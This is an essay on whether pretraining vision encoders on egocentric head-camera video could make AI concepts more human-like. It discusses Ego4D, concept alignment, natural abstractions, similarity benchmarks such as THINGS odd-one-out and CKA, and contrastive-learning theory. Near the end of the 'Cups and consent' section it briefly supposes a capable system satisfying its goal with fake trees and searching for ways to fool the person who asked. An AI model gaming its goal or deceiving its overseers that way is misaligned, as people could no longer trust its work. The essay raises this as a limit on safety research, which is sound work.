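# Pretraining AI on first-person video to make its concepts more like human ones

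## The proposal and the argument for it

First-person (or egocentric) video comes from a camera worn on the head or body and shows roughly what the wearer sees. Most people who collect it want to build robots or augmented-reality glasses. A less common idea is that it could serve AI safety. Vision systems trained on enough of it, early enough, may come to divide the world into the same objects, categories and events that people do. Conceptual alignment is the degree to which an AI system groups, separates and generalises over things as people do. A system could have human-like concepts without sharing people's values.

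An encoder is a neural network that turns an image or a clip into a list of numbers, called its representation, for other systems to use. Those systems treat inputs with similar lists similarly, so the way an encoder arranges its lists amounts to a way of sorting the world. Suppose one copy of an encoder, the photo encoder, learns from photographs on the web, while another copy, the head-camera encoder, learns from video of what people see as they cook, walk to work and mend bicycles. The proposal is that the head-camera encoder would sort the world more as people do.

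These networks learn from unlabelled pictures through self-supervised learning, in which engineers make the training task out of the data itself. For example, the network may have to fill in a hidden patch or recognise that two frames belong to the same clip. A world model, which is closely related to the encoder, has to predict how a scene will change, often given what an agent does in it. All this happens in pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training. Further data, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning come later. The proposal concerns pretraining because the network's categories first take shape there.

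The other part of the answer is the footage. Grauman, Westbury and colleagues (2021) point out in *Ego4D* that a photographer chose to take each web photo, whereas a camera left running records without that selection. The mug in a web photo tends to be upright, clean and in the middle of the frame. In an hour of kitchen footage, the same mug appears at the back of a shelf, behind a thumb, full, empty, and upside down on the rack. A network that must match or predict those frames does better if it represents all these views similarly and represents the mug separately from the table it was on. That is close to what a person means by one object. Video may also improve the network's concepts of events, since it can show pouring from beginning to end and a photograph can't.

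This argument is still conjecture, and training on first-person video could instead make a model's concepts less like human ones. An encoder might group mugs with kettles, for example, only because they appear on the same counter. The camera wearer also chose where to look and what to pick up, whereas the network only receives the recording.

The Ego4D dataset, which Grauman and colleagues introduced, shows what the raw material is like. It holds 3,670 hours of video from 931 wearers in 74 places across 9 countries. Facebook and 13 universities spent two years on it. The teams recruited bakers, carpenters, landscapers and mechanics as well as students, and asked them to wear a camera for one to ten hours at a time, mostly without a script. They chose which activities to cover by consulting a US government survey of how people spend their days, so the videos include cleaning, shopping, car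 repair and talking with colleagues. The footage averages about four hours per person, which is too little to show how anyone's life unfolds.

Grauman and colleagues list several ways in which the sample is skewed. The wearers live mostly in cities and college towns, the pandemic led to a lot of footage of cooking and crafts, and people tended to record the busier hours because the batteries do not last a day. The footage also does not exactly match what the wearer sees. The teams used seven kinds of camera. A GoPro angled down from the forehead gives a sharp view of the hands, while a camera at eye level misses what happens close to the body. Only 45 hours of the footage include a record of where the wearer was looking.

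The project was meant to make AI more capable. Axios (2021), in *Facebook's AI wants to learn the world through human eyes*, attributed it to the need for assistants and robots that can work alongside people, and Grauman and colleagues cite robotics and augmented reality as their motivation. Their benchmark tasks include finding an earlier moment in the footage and forecasting what the wearer will do next. A network could do well on both with concepts very different from ours, so good scores are weak evidence for the proposal.

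### Why a safety researcher might care

Much of AI safety assumes that a system's concepts match ours. Someone who tells a robot to keep knives away from the children assumes that it counts a box cutter as a knife. An overseer who asks a system what it expects to happen may be misled by an honest answer if the system's categories differ from the overseer's. And a system that learns what people want by watching them has to describe their situation as they would.

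Kaj Sotala's *Concept Safety* (2015), a post on the forum LessWrong, discusses an early version of the worry. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom had asked in 2012 how to give an AI a rule such as "stay within this lead box here". The rule is hard to define rigorously. Teaching it by feedback might also fail, since children generalise correctly partly because they share a genetic design with their teachers. Sotala offered the hopeful hypothesis that, for a given task and kind of data, there is a best way to organise the data, and that quite different learners will tend to find it.

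Sotala's evidence came from networks that learn to tell valid sentences from invalid ones. These networks place words in a space where roughly the same step leads from "man" to "woman" and from "king" to "queen", although they weren't trained to do so. When researchers trained a system to place images in such a space, it put pictures of cats near the words for cats, even though its training included no pictures of cats. Sotala himself raised the objection that these spaces would naturally sort the world as humans do, since they were learned from human sentences. He thought that feedback from human operators might convey the same hidden structure to an AI, and he proposed checking this by trying to translate between a person's brain activity and a machine's representation of the same thing.

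In a comment under the post, jacob_cannell put the hypothesis in a stronger form, saying that for a fixed set of criteria, constraints and data there is only one optimal solution, apart from differences in encoding. Sotala replied that people and machines would share that solution only if the same organisation suits both brain cells and digital hardware, and only if the brain has evolved to come near it. The stronger form holds the dataset fixed, so the best organisation may depend on the data. If it does, the optimal solution for a network trained on the pictures people choose to post is different from the one for a child, and changing the data would change the network's optimal solution. Sotala does not draw that conclusion, but the proposal to train on first-person video rests on something like it.

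Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, made the link between concepts and values precise. They used inverse reinforcement learning, in which an observer watches someone act and infers the rewards that would make the actions sensible. The standard method assumes that the person plans with a correct picture of the world. Suppose a pedestrian is standing in a bike lane because she has not noticed that it is one. An observer that assumes she knows will conclude that she wants a bicycle to hit her.

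People plan with what Rane and colleagues call a construal, a simplified picture of the situation that contains only the concepts they are using at the time. The standard observer computes P(R | ζ), the probability of a set of rewards R given the observed path ζ. The alternative is to compute P(R, T̃ | ζ), a joint estimate of the rewards and of T̃, the person's own picture of how actions lead to outcomes. The paper also gives a limit on what it can cost to ignore T̃:

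loss in performance ≤ D × Rmax × γ / (1 − γ)²

Here D is the largest mismatch between the true dynamics and the person's understanding of them, Rmax is the largest reward, and γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight the agent gives to a reward one step later. The factor γ / (1 − γ)² is 90 when γ is 0.9 and 9,900 when γ is 0.99. For a far-sighted agent, a small conceptual mismatch could therefore make the estimate very inaccurate in the worst case.

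Because a worst-case result does not predict what will usually happen, Rane and colleagues also ran a simulation. In their example, Alice prefers a bakery to a fast-food place, but the bakery is in a closed courtyard that she can reach only through unlocked buildings. If she does not realise that some buildings are unlocked, she settles for fast food. On grid mazes with this layout, the standard observer confidently inferred that she preferred fast food. The joint observer, which allowed for what she had understood, inferred her preference correctly, even though she reached the preferred goal in only one of three demonstrations. A hundred human participants who watched the same paths also allowed for her understanding, and their judgements were closer to the joint observer's than to the standard observer's.

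This gives the video proposal only limited support. In the maze, the observer already has the concept of an unlocked building, but Alice does not. The observer needs to model her concepts, which does not require having learned from her point of view. Still, an observer can only consider construals that it can represent. A system with no category for what we call a bike lane could not consider that someone had overlooked one. Training from better viewpoints would have to fill gaps of this kind.

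In a broader essay, *Concept Alignment*, Rane, Bruna and colleagues (2024) collect failures from real systems. An image classifier had learned to label images "wolf" based on the snow behind the animals. A self-driving Uber killed a pedestrian because, on their account, it had no concept of crossing a street away from a crosswalk. In such cases, an ordinary English label refers to a category that differs from the human one. Their remedy nearly reverses the proposal's order. They would start with a language model's representations and then add sensory content to its words, whereas pretraining on video would form sensory categories before the model learns any words.

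### Who has proposed it

No laboratory appears to have announced that it pretrains on first-person video to make a system's concepts more human. The closest proposal is a forum post, *Lifelogging for Alignment & Immortality*, which calls for a massive first-person dataset for pretraining large models and says that modest resources would be enough to collect it. The post gives safety as one reason and a sort of digital afterlife as another. It argues that a model trained on enough of people's lives would imitate how they behave. This differs from giving a model human concepts, since a network might predict the movement of a wearer's hand from features that no person would recognise as concepts. One commenter on the post objected that most video recording is useless at present because it contains so little information that a text description could replace it. A debate under another post, *Nature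 less than nurture for AIs*, touches on replacing a human child with a video camera and training a network on the stream.

Several research groups train models on first-person video, but not with the aim of making their concepts more like human ones. *Exo2Ego* (2025) opens with embodied cognition, the theory that physical interaction shapes thought, and calls first-person video a vital pathway for AI to understand human experience, but it reports performance on video-understanding tasks. At New York University, Wai Keen Vong, Brenden Lake and colleagues trained a model to learn words from what a single child saw and heard. According to Scientific American, they were interested in how little data a learner needs. Meta's *EgoBabyVLM* (2026) trains models on footage from infants and adults to measure how well the models connect words with what is in view.

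Other work has the same aim but uses a different method. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024) starts from a finished vision model and fine-tunes it using a teacher network that imitates human similarity judgements. Lampinen and Greff (2025), in *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do*, describe work at Google DeepMind that likewise reorganises a model's existing visual representations. *From Model Training to Model Raising* (2025) uses similar vocabulary but involves no video. Its aim is to have values form from the first token onward, by recasting the training text of language models "from a first-person perspective", as lived experience.

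### The argument in six premises

No single paper states the whole case. Put together from these pieces, it runs as follows.

1. The views on which a network trains shape the concepts it forms, and the architecture and the training task do not settle the matter by themselves.
2. First-person views in particular push those concepts towards human ones.
3. People can collect enough of this footage, and varied enough footage, to pretrain a serious model.
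4. The effect lasts. A network that goes on to learn from web data, instructions and rewards keeps the categories it began with, or enough of them.
5. Nothing cheaper does the same job. The obvious rival is text, which people wrote with human concepts in the first place.
6. The concepts that the footage affects are ones that matter for safety.

The argument needs all six claims. Experiments and cost estimates can test the first five. The sixth is a different sort of claim, because all of those experiments could succeed and the resulting encoder could have a human concept of a mug without being any safer as a result.

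### Cups and consent

Kitchen footage shows the shape, size and use that mostly determine whether something is a cup. But whether an act was harmful or consensual depends largely on things video doesn't show. A surgeon and an attacker both put a knife into a body. Whether a hand on a shoulder is welcome depends on what the two people have said to each other and whether either felt free to object.

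Ego4D makes the difficulty worse. Of its 3,670 hours of video, 2,535 have sound, and in 612 the people on screen agreed to leave their faces unblurred. In public places the teams generally had to blur faces. Much of the footage therefore lacks the facial expressions or tone of voice that might let a bystander guess at consent. The footage with sound also includes speech, and a network that learned something about consent from speech would have learned it from language, with little help from the first-person view.

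Rane and colleagues make a similar distinction in their 2024 essay. One person hears "apple" and thinks of a sweet red one while another thinks of a tart green one, but they understand each other because their experiences of apples are similar enough. For concepts like love or democracy, shared experience is often not enough even between humans, though it gives them a place to start the discussion. A lifetime in a human body does not give people a common concept of democracy, so a few thousand hours of video will not give an AI and a person one either.

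The remaining part of the sixth premise is that values depend on concepts of the things they concern. John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, observes in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* that people care about things like trees, cars and other people, and not directly about quantum states. A rule against harming people has no effect in a system that can't identify people. Similarly, a household robot told to keep medicine out of a toddler's reach needs the concepts of medicine, toddler and reach, and a head-mounted camera should show reach well. The premise therefore looks sound for robots and cars, but weak for a system that works through text and code, where the feared harms are more like deception or fraud.

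A further doubt applies to concrete concepts such as "cup" as well as abstract ones such as "consent". The forum post *Some thoughts on human abstractions* illustrates it with the concept "tree". Training a network to predict people encourages it to learn the procedure people use to judge whether something is a tree, and a good enough fake will fool that procedure. It does much less to teach the network what a tree actually is. If someone then builds a system to pursue "trees" in the learned sense, papier-mâché trees will satisfy its goal. A footnote extends the argument to images and video. A commenter suggested that the fallible human concept may be good enough for a system that is not optimising very hard. The author found that plausible, but was worried about systems far beyond human ability. I think the proposal has the same limit, because a human-like concept of a tree helps a system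 understand a request about trees but gives no protection against a system that is searching for ways to fool the person who asked.

### Would a network find our concepts anyway?

The natural abstraction hypothesis, as stated in Wentworth's post, could make pretraining on first-person video unnecessary. It holds that for most physical systems, a short summary contains all the information that matters far away from the system. For example, a gear contains an enormous number of atoms, but its angle of rotation is all one needs to know about it to predict how the gearbox will behave. The hypothesis also holds that these summaries are the concepts people use in daily thought and language, and that a wide variety of learners will arrive at approximately the same ones.

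The evidence that many systems learn similar abstractions is thin so far. In *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, an AXRP podcast interview, Wentworth describes a theorem about worlds in which things directly affect only their neighbours. In such worlds, information survives over long distances only if each step passes it on almost perfectly. He says the mathematics does not yet cover which kinds of learner would converge. *Natural Abstractions*, a critical summary of his programme, separates the claim that many systems learn similar abstractions from his mathematical account of them, and criticises the programme's progress so far. AISafety.info, a site that publishes introductions to the field, says that nobody knows whether the hypothesis is true. The few comparisons available, between humans, some animals and current AI systems, are consistent with it.

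If all networks learn the same concepts given enough data and capacity, training an encoder on head-camera video instead of photos will not change the concepts it ends up with, and will at most help it learn them faster. If concepts instead depend heavily on experience, the footage may matter a good deal, but so may everything it leaves out, such as touch, effort, hunger and being told off. A network that has only watched video might still sort the world in ways that no person does. The proposal therefore requires that concepts depend on what a learner sees, but not on every other difference between a network and a child.

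That middle ground may well exist, because convergence could hold for only some concepts. A commenter on Wentworth's post believes that useful abstractions exist, but not the much stronger claim that there is a unique set of them. Wentworth allows that some human concepts may not match the natural boundaries. When his interviewer raised the whale, which some old texts class as a fish, he replied that it sits at the edge of two clusters. "Fish" is the more useful category for thinking about the shape of its body, and "mammal" is more useful for thinking about its genes and metabolism. Both groupings can be learned, and a learner will rely on whichever helps with what it has to predict.

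Viewpoint enters the theory in much the same way. The interview gives the example of a house that broadcasts *The Simpsons* from a directional antenna. Only air in the beam's path carries the episode, so which facts about the house matter far away depends on the direction from the house. A camera on someone's forehead likewise records from one particular place, at human height and behind a pair of working hands.

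If partial convergence is right, head-camera footage should add little to a network's understanding of solid or falling objects, which any competent learner will probably work out. It should have more effect on categories that reflect human bodies and everyday tasks, such as what is within reach, what can serve as a container, or where one action stops and the next begins. According to AISafety.info, any specific human conception of value is unlikely to be a natural abstraction, so convergence will probably not supply moral concepts, and the footage does not show them.

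## What counts as a match between human and machine concepts

There are at least four ways to check whether the robot that has to keep knives away from the children has the parents' concept of a knife. It could pass some of these checks and fail others.

One way to test for a match is to look at which things the system treats as alike. Most people would say a kitchen knife is more like a box cutter than like a stapler. If the similarities among the system's representations match people's judgments across many such comparisons, the system shares their similarity structure.

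A concept's extension is the set of things that fall under it. For the parents, "knives" probably includes the box cutter and may or may not include the butter knife. Because human concepts have blurry boundaries, researchers have to measure people's concepts as well as the machine's. *THINGSplus*, a set of human ratings covering 1,854 objects, records how typical members are of each of 53 broad categories and how consistently people name the object in a photo.

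Generalisation means applying a concept to cases the learner has not met. In *Human-like Cognitive Generalization for Large Models via Brain-in-the-loop Supervision*, Chen, Qi and colleagues (2025) gave image encoders one labelled photo for each of eight broad categories, then tested them on unfamiliar members. For example, an encoder whose only example of a bird was a swan had to classify an owl as a bird. An easier version used 50 narrow categories such as "swan". When the researchers replaced a small version of DINOv2, a self-supervised encoder, with one about 14 times larger, accuracy rose from 75% to 86% on the narrow categories but fell from 54% to 53% on the broad ones. These scores measure agreement with fixed labels. Testing whether an encoder generalises as people do would require showing people the same single examples and comparing their guesses with the encoder's.

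A system can also share people's error pattern, which means going wrong on the same items. Athreya and Malladi (2026), in *More Accurate, Less Human*, asked 45 models to identify objects from black silhouettes, and compared the answers with those of ten people from an earlier study. Simply counting how often a model and a person are both right or both wrong would be misleading. Two observers who are each right 95% of the time will agree in this sense on 90.5% of items even if their errors are unrelated. Athreya and Malladi therefore used a measure called error consistency, which corrects for this:

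κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The expected agreement is the agreement that the two accuracies would produce by chance. κ is 0 when the errors overlap only as much as chance predicts, and 1 when they fall on exactly the same items. Among the ten people, κ averaged 0.49 between pairs.

Accuracy was a poor guide to κ. People identified 72% of the silhouettes correctly. SigLIP, an encoder trained on images with captions, identified 84%, but its κ was only 0.37. CLIP, which is trained in a similar way, got 75% right and had a κ of 0.45. Of the 45 models, 34 were more accurate than people, and only four of those matched human error consistency. The test had 80 silhouettes, so the individual scores are rough. κ also doesn't distinguish between wrong answers, so if a person mistakes a bear for a dog and a model mistakes it for a truck, they count as agreeing.

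Matching brain recordings is also different from matching people's judgements. Hebart, Contier and colleagues (2023), in *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets*, compared people's similarity judgements with brain scans of three people looking at pictures of objects, and found that the two corresponded mostly in higher visual areas. An encoder could therefore predict activity in early visual areas well and still group objects in ways that no person would. Brain activity and behaviour are connected, though. When Chen and colleagues trained encoders on brain scans, agreement with people's similarity choices rose from 44% to 50%. E, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition*, reported that training a model on human choices made its representations more like brain activity. But they treated every decrease as noise and set it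 to almost zero in their brain maps, so the maps could only show gains.

### The odd-one-out task

Much of the evidence on similarity structure comes from one task. A person sees photos of three objects and picks the one least like the other two. The photos come from THINGS, a database of 1,854 objects that people can easily name. Hebart and colleagues gathered 4.70 million of these choices from 12,340 people online. This is a small sample, since 1,854 objects make about 1.06 billion possible triplets.

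Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022) give the same test to encoders in *Human Alignment of Neural Network Representations*. They use the encoder's representations to compute how similar each pair of images in a triplet is. The image left out of the most similar pair is the encoder's odd one out. The encoder's score is the share of triplets on which it picks the same image as the person did.

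Here is an example with invented numbers. Real representations contain hundreds of numbers, and few of them have an obvious meaning, but suppose that an encoder uses just two. The first is high for things with blades, and the second for things found in offices. It represents a kitchen knife as (5, 0), a box cutter as (4, 3) and a stapler as (0, 5). The usual measure is cosine similarity:

similarity of a and b = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂) / (length of a × length of b)

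All three lists have length 5, so the similarity of the knife and the box cutter is (5 × 4 + 0 × 3) / 25 = 0.8. The encoder that produces these lists is the blade encoder. The office encoder differs only in representing the box cutter as (3, 4).

| Pair | Blade encoder | Office encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Knife and box cutter | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Box cutter and stapler | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Knife and stapler | 0 | 0 |

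The blade encoder's closest pair is the knife and the box cutter, so its odd one out is the stapler. The office encoder's closest pair is the box cutter and the stapler, so its odd one out is the knife. If the person picked the stapler, only the blade encoder scores a point.

No encoder can score 100%, because people disagree. Given a cat, a dog and a candelabra, nearly everyone will pick the candelabra, but people are much more likely to disagree about a knife, a table and a candelabra. To measure the disagreement, researchers collected 25 answers to each of 1,000 triplets. If 17 people choose the table and eight choose the candelabra, an encoder does best by choosing the table, which matches 68% of the answers. Muttenthaler and colleagues give the highest achievable score over all the triplets as 67.22%, and Hebart and colleagues calculated it as 67.67% and 68.74% from later samples. Guessing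 gets 33%, so 50% is about halfway between guessing and the maximum.

People agreed with themselves more often than with each other, repeating their own choice 86% of the time. The repeat came only 16 to 20 triplets later, though, so some may have remembered their answer. Part of the disagreement therefore seems to reflect lasting differences between people, which would mean an encoder has no single human similarity structure to match.

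The instruction to pick the least similar object also leaves open what "similar" means. Zheng, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior*, point out that a tomato and milk go together when the third object is a table, but perhaps not when it is wine. An encoder with fixed representations can handle this, because wine and milk form a closer pair. Other effects of context are harder to capture with fixed representations. Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues (2026), in *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment*, used judgements that people had made with an extra image in view. When that image was a deer, people picked the canoe as the odd one out from a canoe, a dog and a horse-drawn cart. A model that ignored the deer picked the dog, because it grouped the cart and the canoe as vehicles. Letting the context change how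 much each feature counted improved agreement with people by up to 15%. In *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity* (2026), each question covers only one aspect of the images to deal with the ambiguity, since two frames of a video can share a camera angle but differ in where a cup's handle points.

### CKA and linear probes

Centered kernel alignment, or CKA, compares two whole arrangements at once. Researchers run the same items through both systems and, for each system, make a table of how similar every item is to every other. They then centre each table by subtracting its row and column averages, and treat the two tables as two long lists of numbers. CKA is the cosine similarity of those lists:

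CKA = (K · L) / (|K| × |L|)

K and L are the centred tables. A score of 1 means the two systems arrange the items identically, apart from overall scale, and 0 means the arrangements have nothing in common.

CKA can compare systems that use lists of different lengths, and the order of the numbers makes no difference. Swapping the two numbers in each of the blade encoder's lists would change the lists but not the pattern of similarities among them, so CKA with the original would still be 1. The method also works for people, because Hebart and colleagues used the odd-one-out choices to fit a list of 66 numbers to each object, and a researcher can compare those lists with a network's. *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models* (Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) made such a comparison for 77 language models, using 128 of the THINGS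 objects. Its main measure was not CKA, but CKA gave closely related results. Scores on standard benchmarks did not fully explain which models were most like people.

CKA's weakness is that it reduces the comparison to one number, which depends on the items chosen. If half are animals and half are vehicles, two systems may score well just because both keep the two groups apart, even if one does not separate dogs from wolves. Takahashi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Fine- and Coarse-grained Structural Correspondences*, raised this problem for a similar score based on correlation. They had an algorithm match the objects in a model's arrangement to those in the human arrangement without being told which objects corresponded. For CLIP models, it found the right object about 20% of the time. For self-supervised models trained on images alone, it did no better than chance on individual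 objects but beat chance on broad categories such as animals or tools.

Linear probing is a narrower test in which researchers freeze the encoder and train a simple classifier on its representations, for example to predict whether a photo shows something with a blade. If the classifier works on new photos, the information is present in the representations and easy to extract, but the encoder may not group things by it. In the example above, a probe that outputs "blade" whenever the first number exceeds 2 classifies all three objects correctly with the office encoder, although that encoder groups the box cutter with the stapler.

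Muttenthaler and colleagues also train a probe on human odd-one-out choices to stretch and rotate the representations, and they test it on objects left out of its training. For example, doubling the first number in the office encoder's lists would make the stapler its odd one out. A good score after such a change shows that the encoder's arrangement needs only a simple adjustment to become human-like, but the score is partly due to the human choices used to train the probe.

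### Three hard cases

Two robots use the blade encoder. The first counts an object as a knife if its similarity to a kitchen knife is above 0.7, while the second requires 0.9. They answer every odd-one-out question identically and have a CKA of 1, but only the first keeps the box cutter, at 0.8, away from the children. Their knife concepts share a similarity structure but differ in extension, the set of objects each concept covers. No test of similarity could reveal this difference, so someone has to ask each system directly what it counts as a knife. Extension matters more than similarity for an instruction like the parents', yet the largest human dataset here is about similarity.

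A model could match people on every photo in THINGS, where the objects are central and easy to identify, and still fail to recognise a mug upside down on a drying rack. If people can't recognise the mug either, there is no mismatch. If they recognise it at once, the model shares our similarity structure for typical photos but does not generalise as we do. An encoder trained on head-camera footage might become more human-like in just these unusual cases, which THINGS leaves out. It might also score worse on THINGS merely because it has seen few tidy photos, so a fair comparison would need both typical and unusual test images.

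Two models may also agree with each other but not with people. Athreya and Malladi report a crude example in which several small multimodal models chose the object in the same position in nearly every triplet. Two models that always choose the first object would agree with each other 100% of the time, but with people 39% of the time, because the human choice came first in 39% of the triplets. More capable models could share a less obvious habit, such as grouping objects by background, if they learned from the same web photos. High CKA between networks is therefore evidence that they converge, but we need human data to tell whether they converge on human concepts.

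### How current models score

Athreya and Malladi tested current models on 500 THINGS triplets, and the best scored well above chance but well below the ceiling. They computed encoders' answers from cosine similarities and asked multimodal chat models to reply in text.

| Model | Type | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Multimodal chat model | 56.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | Multimodal chat model | 51.4% |
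| CLIP-B/32 | Encoder, images and text | 49.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Multimodal chat model | 47.6% |
| DINOv2-B | Encoder, images only | 43.2% |
| MAE-B | Encoder, images only | 36.4% |

Each score has a margin of error of about four percentage points, so the order of neighbouring models means little. Athreya and Malladi compare the scores with a ceiling of 86.3%, which matches how often one person repeats a choice. GPT-5.5 is much closer to the ceiling of roughly 67% that applies between people. Newer or larger models did not reliably score higher. GPT-5-Nano, the smallest of the commercial models, scored 54.6%, while GPT-5.4 scored 39.2%.

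How researchers ask the question also has a large effect on how often models agree with people. E and colleagues tested three sizes of Qwen3-VL, an open multimodal model, on 453,642 triplets held out of training. When the models had to answer at once, they agreed with people on 37% to 41% of triplets, and the largest model did worst. When they reasoned in text first, agreement rose to between 52% and 55%. Training on human choices brought it to 56% or 57%. The seven open multimodal models in Athreya and Malladi's test had to answer briefly and scored between 32% and 39%, so their low scores may partly reflect how they produce answers rather than how they represent the objects.

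THINGS scores also cover only one level of similarity. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) treats THINGS as a test of coarse, semantic similarity and uses other data for fine visual similarity. Models can learn much of the coarse similarity from text alone. According to *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025), representations from language models predict people's choices on THINGS photos, though they too fall short of the ceiling.

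DINOv2 is the most useful baseline in the table for the video proposal, because a head-camera encoder would also be self-supervised. Its score of 43% is less than a third of the way from guessing to the ceiling, so better training views could raise it substantially if the views are what limits it.

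## How the choice of training views shapes what a network learns

The clearest account of how training views could limit an encoder comes from contrastive learning, a form of self-supervised learning in which a network learns which pictures belong together. An engineer takes a batch of pictures and makes two views of each, for example by cropping it in two places. Two views of the same picture form a positive pair, and views of different pictures form negative pairs. Training adjusts the network so that its representations are similar within positive pairs and different within negative pairs.

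The usual loss, or quantity that training reduces, is InfoNCE, which von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021) analyse in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*. For picture i in a batch of K pictures, it is:

Lᵢ = −log [ exp(sim(zᵢ, zᵢ′) / τ) / Σⱼ exp(sim(zᵢ, zⱼ′) / τ) ]

Here zᵢ and zᵢ′ are the representations of the two views of picture i, and sim is a measure of similarity, usually cosine similarity. The sum runs over the second views of all K pictures, so it includes the right partner and K − 1 wrong ones. The engineer chooses the temperature τ, a positive number that magnifies differences in similarity when it is small. The fraction is the probability that the network assigns to the right partner, and the loss falls towards 0 as that probability approaches 1.

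Suppose a batch holds photos of a mug, a kettle and a shoe, and τ is 0.5. The mug's two views have a similarity of 0.8, and its similarity to each of the other two objects is 0.2. The fraction comes to 0.62 and the loss to 0.47. Suppose the engineer then tints one view of the mug red and the other blue. If the network encodes colour, the similarity of the two views might drop to 0.5, which would raise the loss to 0.74. Training therefore pushes the network to stop encoding colour. The network can't solve the task by giving every picture the same representation, because all the similarities would then be 1 and the loss would be log 3, or 1.10. It lowers the loss by encoding features that a picture's two views share and that distinguish the picture from others.

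### Photo crops and video frames

The rule for making positive pairs, or view scheme, therefore affects which features a network encodes. Von Kügelgen and colleagues tested this on computer-rendered images of seven objects, including a teapot, a hare and a cow, under coloured lights and on coloured backgrounds. They trained encoders with different view schemes and measured how well they could recover each property of the scene from the encoders' representations. A score of 1 means perfect recovery. For hue, 0 means no recovery, while guessing the object's class would score about 0.14.

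| Change between the two views | Object class | Object hue | Background hue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour distortion | 0.42 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Large crops | 0.28 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Large crops and colour distortion | 0.97 | 0.28 | 0.01 |

With crops alone, the encoder could match views by their background colour, and it learned little about what the object was. Distorting the colours as well prevented this, and the class score rose to 0.97. This is why training on photos usually combines cropping with colour distortion. But matching colour-distorted views does little to make an encoder represent colour, which people use to tell a lemon from a lime.

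Another way to get two training views is to take video frames a second apart. In that second the camera wearer may turn a blue mug, lean over it or cast a shadow on it, but the mug stays blue. A network that has to match the two frames should learn to ignore the mug's pose and the lighting, and it can keep the colour. The principle that inputs close in time should have similar representations is called temporal slowness. Von Kügelgen and colleagues did not train on video, so the prediction about colour is inferred from the theory, though the large-crop row agrees with it.

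Engineers often mix the two schemes. For *Temporal Slowness in Central Vision Drives Semantic Object Learning*, Schaumlöffel, Aubret and colleagues (2026) trained on Ego4D using a photo method that already changes colours, and added pairs of frames up to one or three seconds apart. Training this way still encourages the network to discard colour, so the footage alone does not determine the view scheme.

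### What the theorem guarantees

Von Kügelgen and colleagues also proved a result about what such a learner recovers. They suppose that hidden variables, or latents, lie behind every picture. Content c is the part that the two views share, and style s is the part that may change. A fixed process f produces the pictures, so one view is f(c, s) and the other is f(c, s̃), where s̃ is the changed style. The encoder g minimises

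E‖g(x) − g(x̃)‖² − H(g(x))

where x and x̃ are the two views, E is the average over pairs, and H is entropy, a measure of how spread out the representations are. InfoNCE approximates this objective when there are many negatives. The theorem says that the best encoder computes h(c), where h is some invertible function. In other words, the representation contains all the information about content and none of the information in style that is independent of content.

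The argument has two steps. If the representation depended on style, some pairs would have different representations, which would raise the first term. If it left out part of the content, the representations could be more spread out, which would lower the total. The theorem allows content to influence style, as when bananas tend to be yellow. It does need several other assumptions, and head-camera footage strains most of them:

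- The process f is smooth and reversible, so each picture has only one possible set of latents. A thumb over a mug's handle breaks this assumption, because a mug and a cup without a handle could then produce the same frame.
- The latents vary continuously and can take almost any combination of values, whereas many human categories are discrete.
- The two views have exactly the same content, and every style variable has some chance of changing.
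- The representation has as many numbers as there are content variables, the data is unlimited, and training finds the best possible solution.

In simulations with five content and five style variables, the learned representation explained at least 98% of the variation in content (R²). It explained only 7% of the variation in style when all the variables were independent, but 80% when content influenced style, since even a representation of content alone reveals a good deal about style when the two are related. When the researchers let the encoder output more numbers than there were content variables, it used the extra ones for style.

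An encoder can miss content when the assumptions fail. In experiments with rendered images, the object's class never changed within a pair, so it should have counted as content under every scheme, but with colour distortion alone it scored only 0.42. Von Kügelgen and colleagues think the encoder used shortcuts, partly because editing an image can introduce patterns absent from the original scenes.

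Even if every assumption holds, "content" just means whatever the pairs share. The theorem does not identify the individual content variables or set the boundary between "cup" and "bowl". It also doesn't determine which things are most alike, because h can be any invertible function. For example, a smooth, invertible function turns the lists of the blade encoder from the previous section into those of the office encoder, so both contain the same information and are equally good by the theorem's standard. Yet the odd one out is the stapler for the blade encoder and the kitchen knife for the office encoder.

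### One second or five minutes

With video, the engineer also has to choose how far apart in time the frames in a pair should be. In an invented example, a camera wearer on average keeps one viewpoint for one second, looks at one object for 20 seconds, and stays in one room for 20 minutes. If each of these ends at random, the chance that it lasts through a gap of t seconds is e^(−t/T), where T is its average duration in seconds.

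| Feature | Average duration | Unchanged after 1 second | Unchanged after 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viewpoint | 1 second | 37% | About 0% |
| Object | 20 seconds | 95% | About 0% |
| Room | 20 minutes | 99.9% | 78% |

One-second pairs favour a representation of the object and the room, and discourage one of the viewpoint. Five-minute pairs leave only the room.

Now suppose the wearer divides her time between a kitchen, where she looks equally often at a knife and bread, and a workshop, where she looks equally often at a chisel and glue. Training pairs each frame of the knife with whatever she is looking at five minutes later, which is the knife 39% of the time, the bread 39%, the chisel 11% and the glue 11%. Frames of bread have the same mix of partners, so telling bread from the knife doesn't help the network match frames to their partners, but separating both from the chisel does.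 The network therefore groups the knife with bread instead of with another blade.

With one-second pairs, the partner of a knife frame shows the knife about 95% of the time and bread about 5%. The network now has to distinguish the two, and encoding the knife's shape helps it do so. That may place the knife near the chisel, since they look alike. But the pairs almost never put the knife and the chisel together, so any grouping of blades has to come from their appearance or from some other kind of training. Temporal slowness explains how a network could learn that two views show one object better than it explains how a network could learn a category whose members are kept in different rooms.

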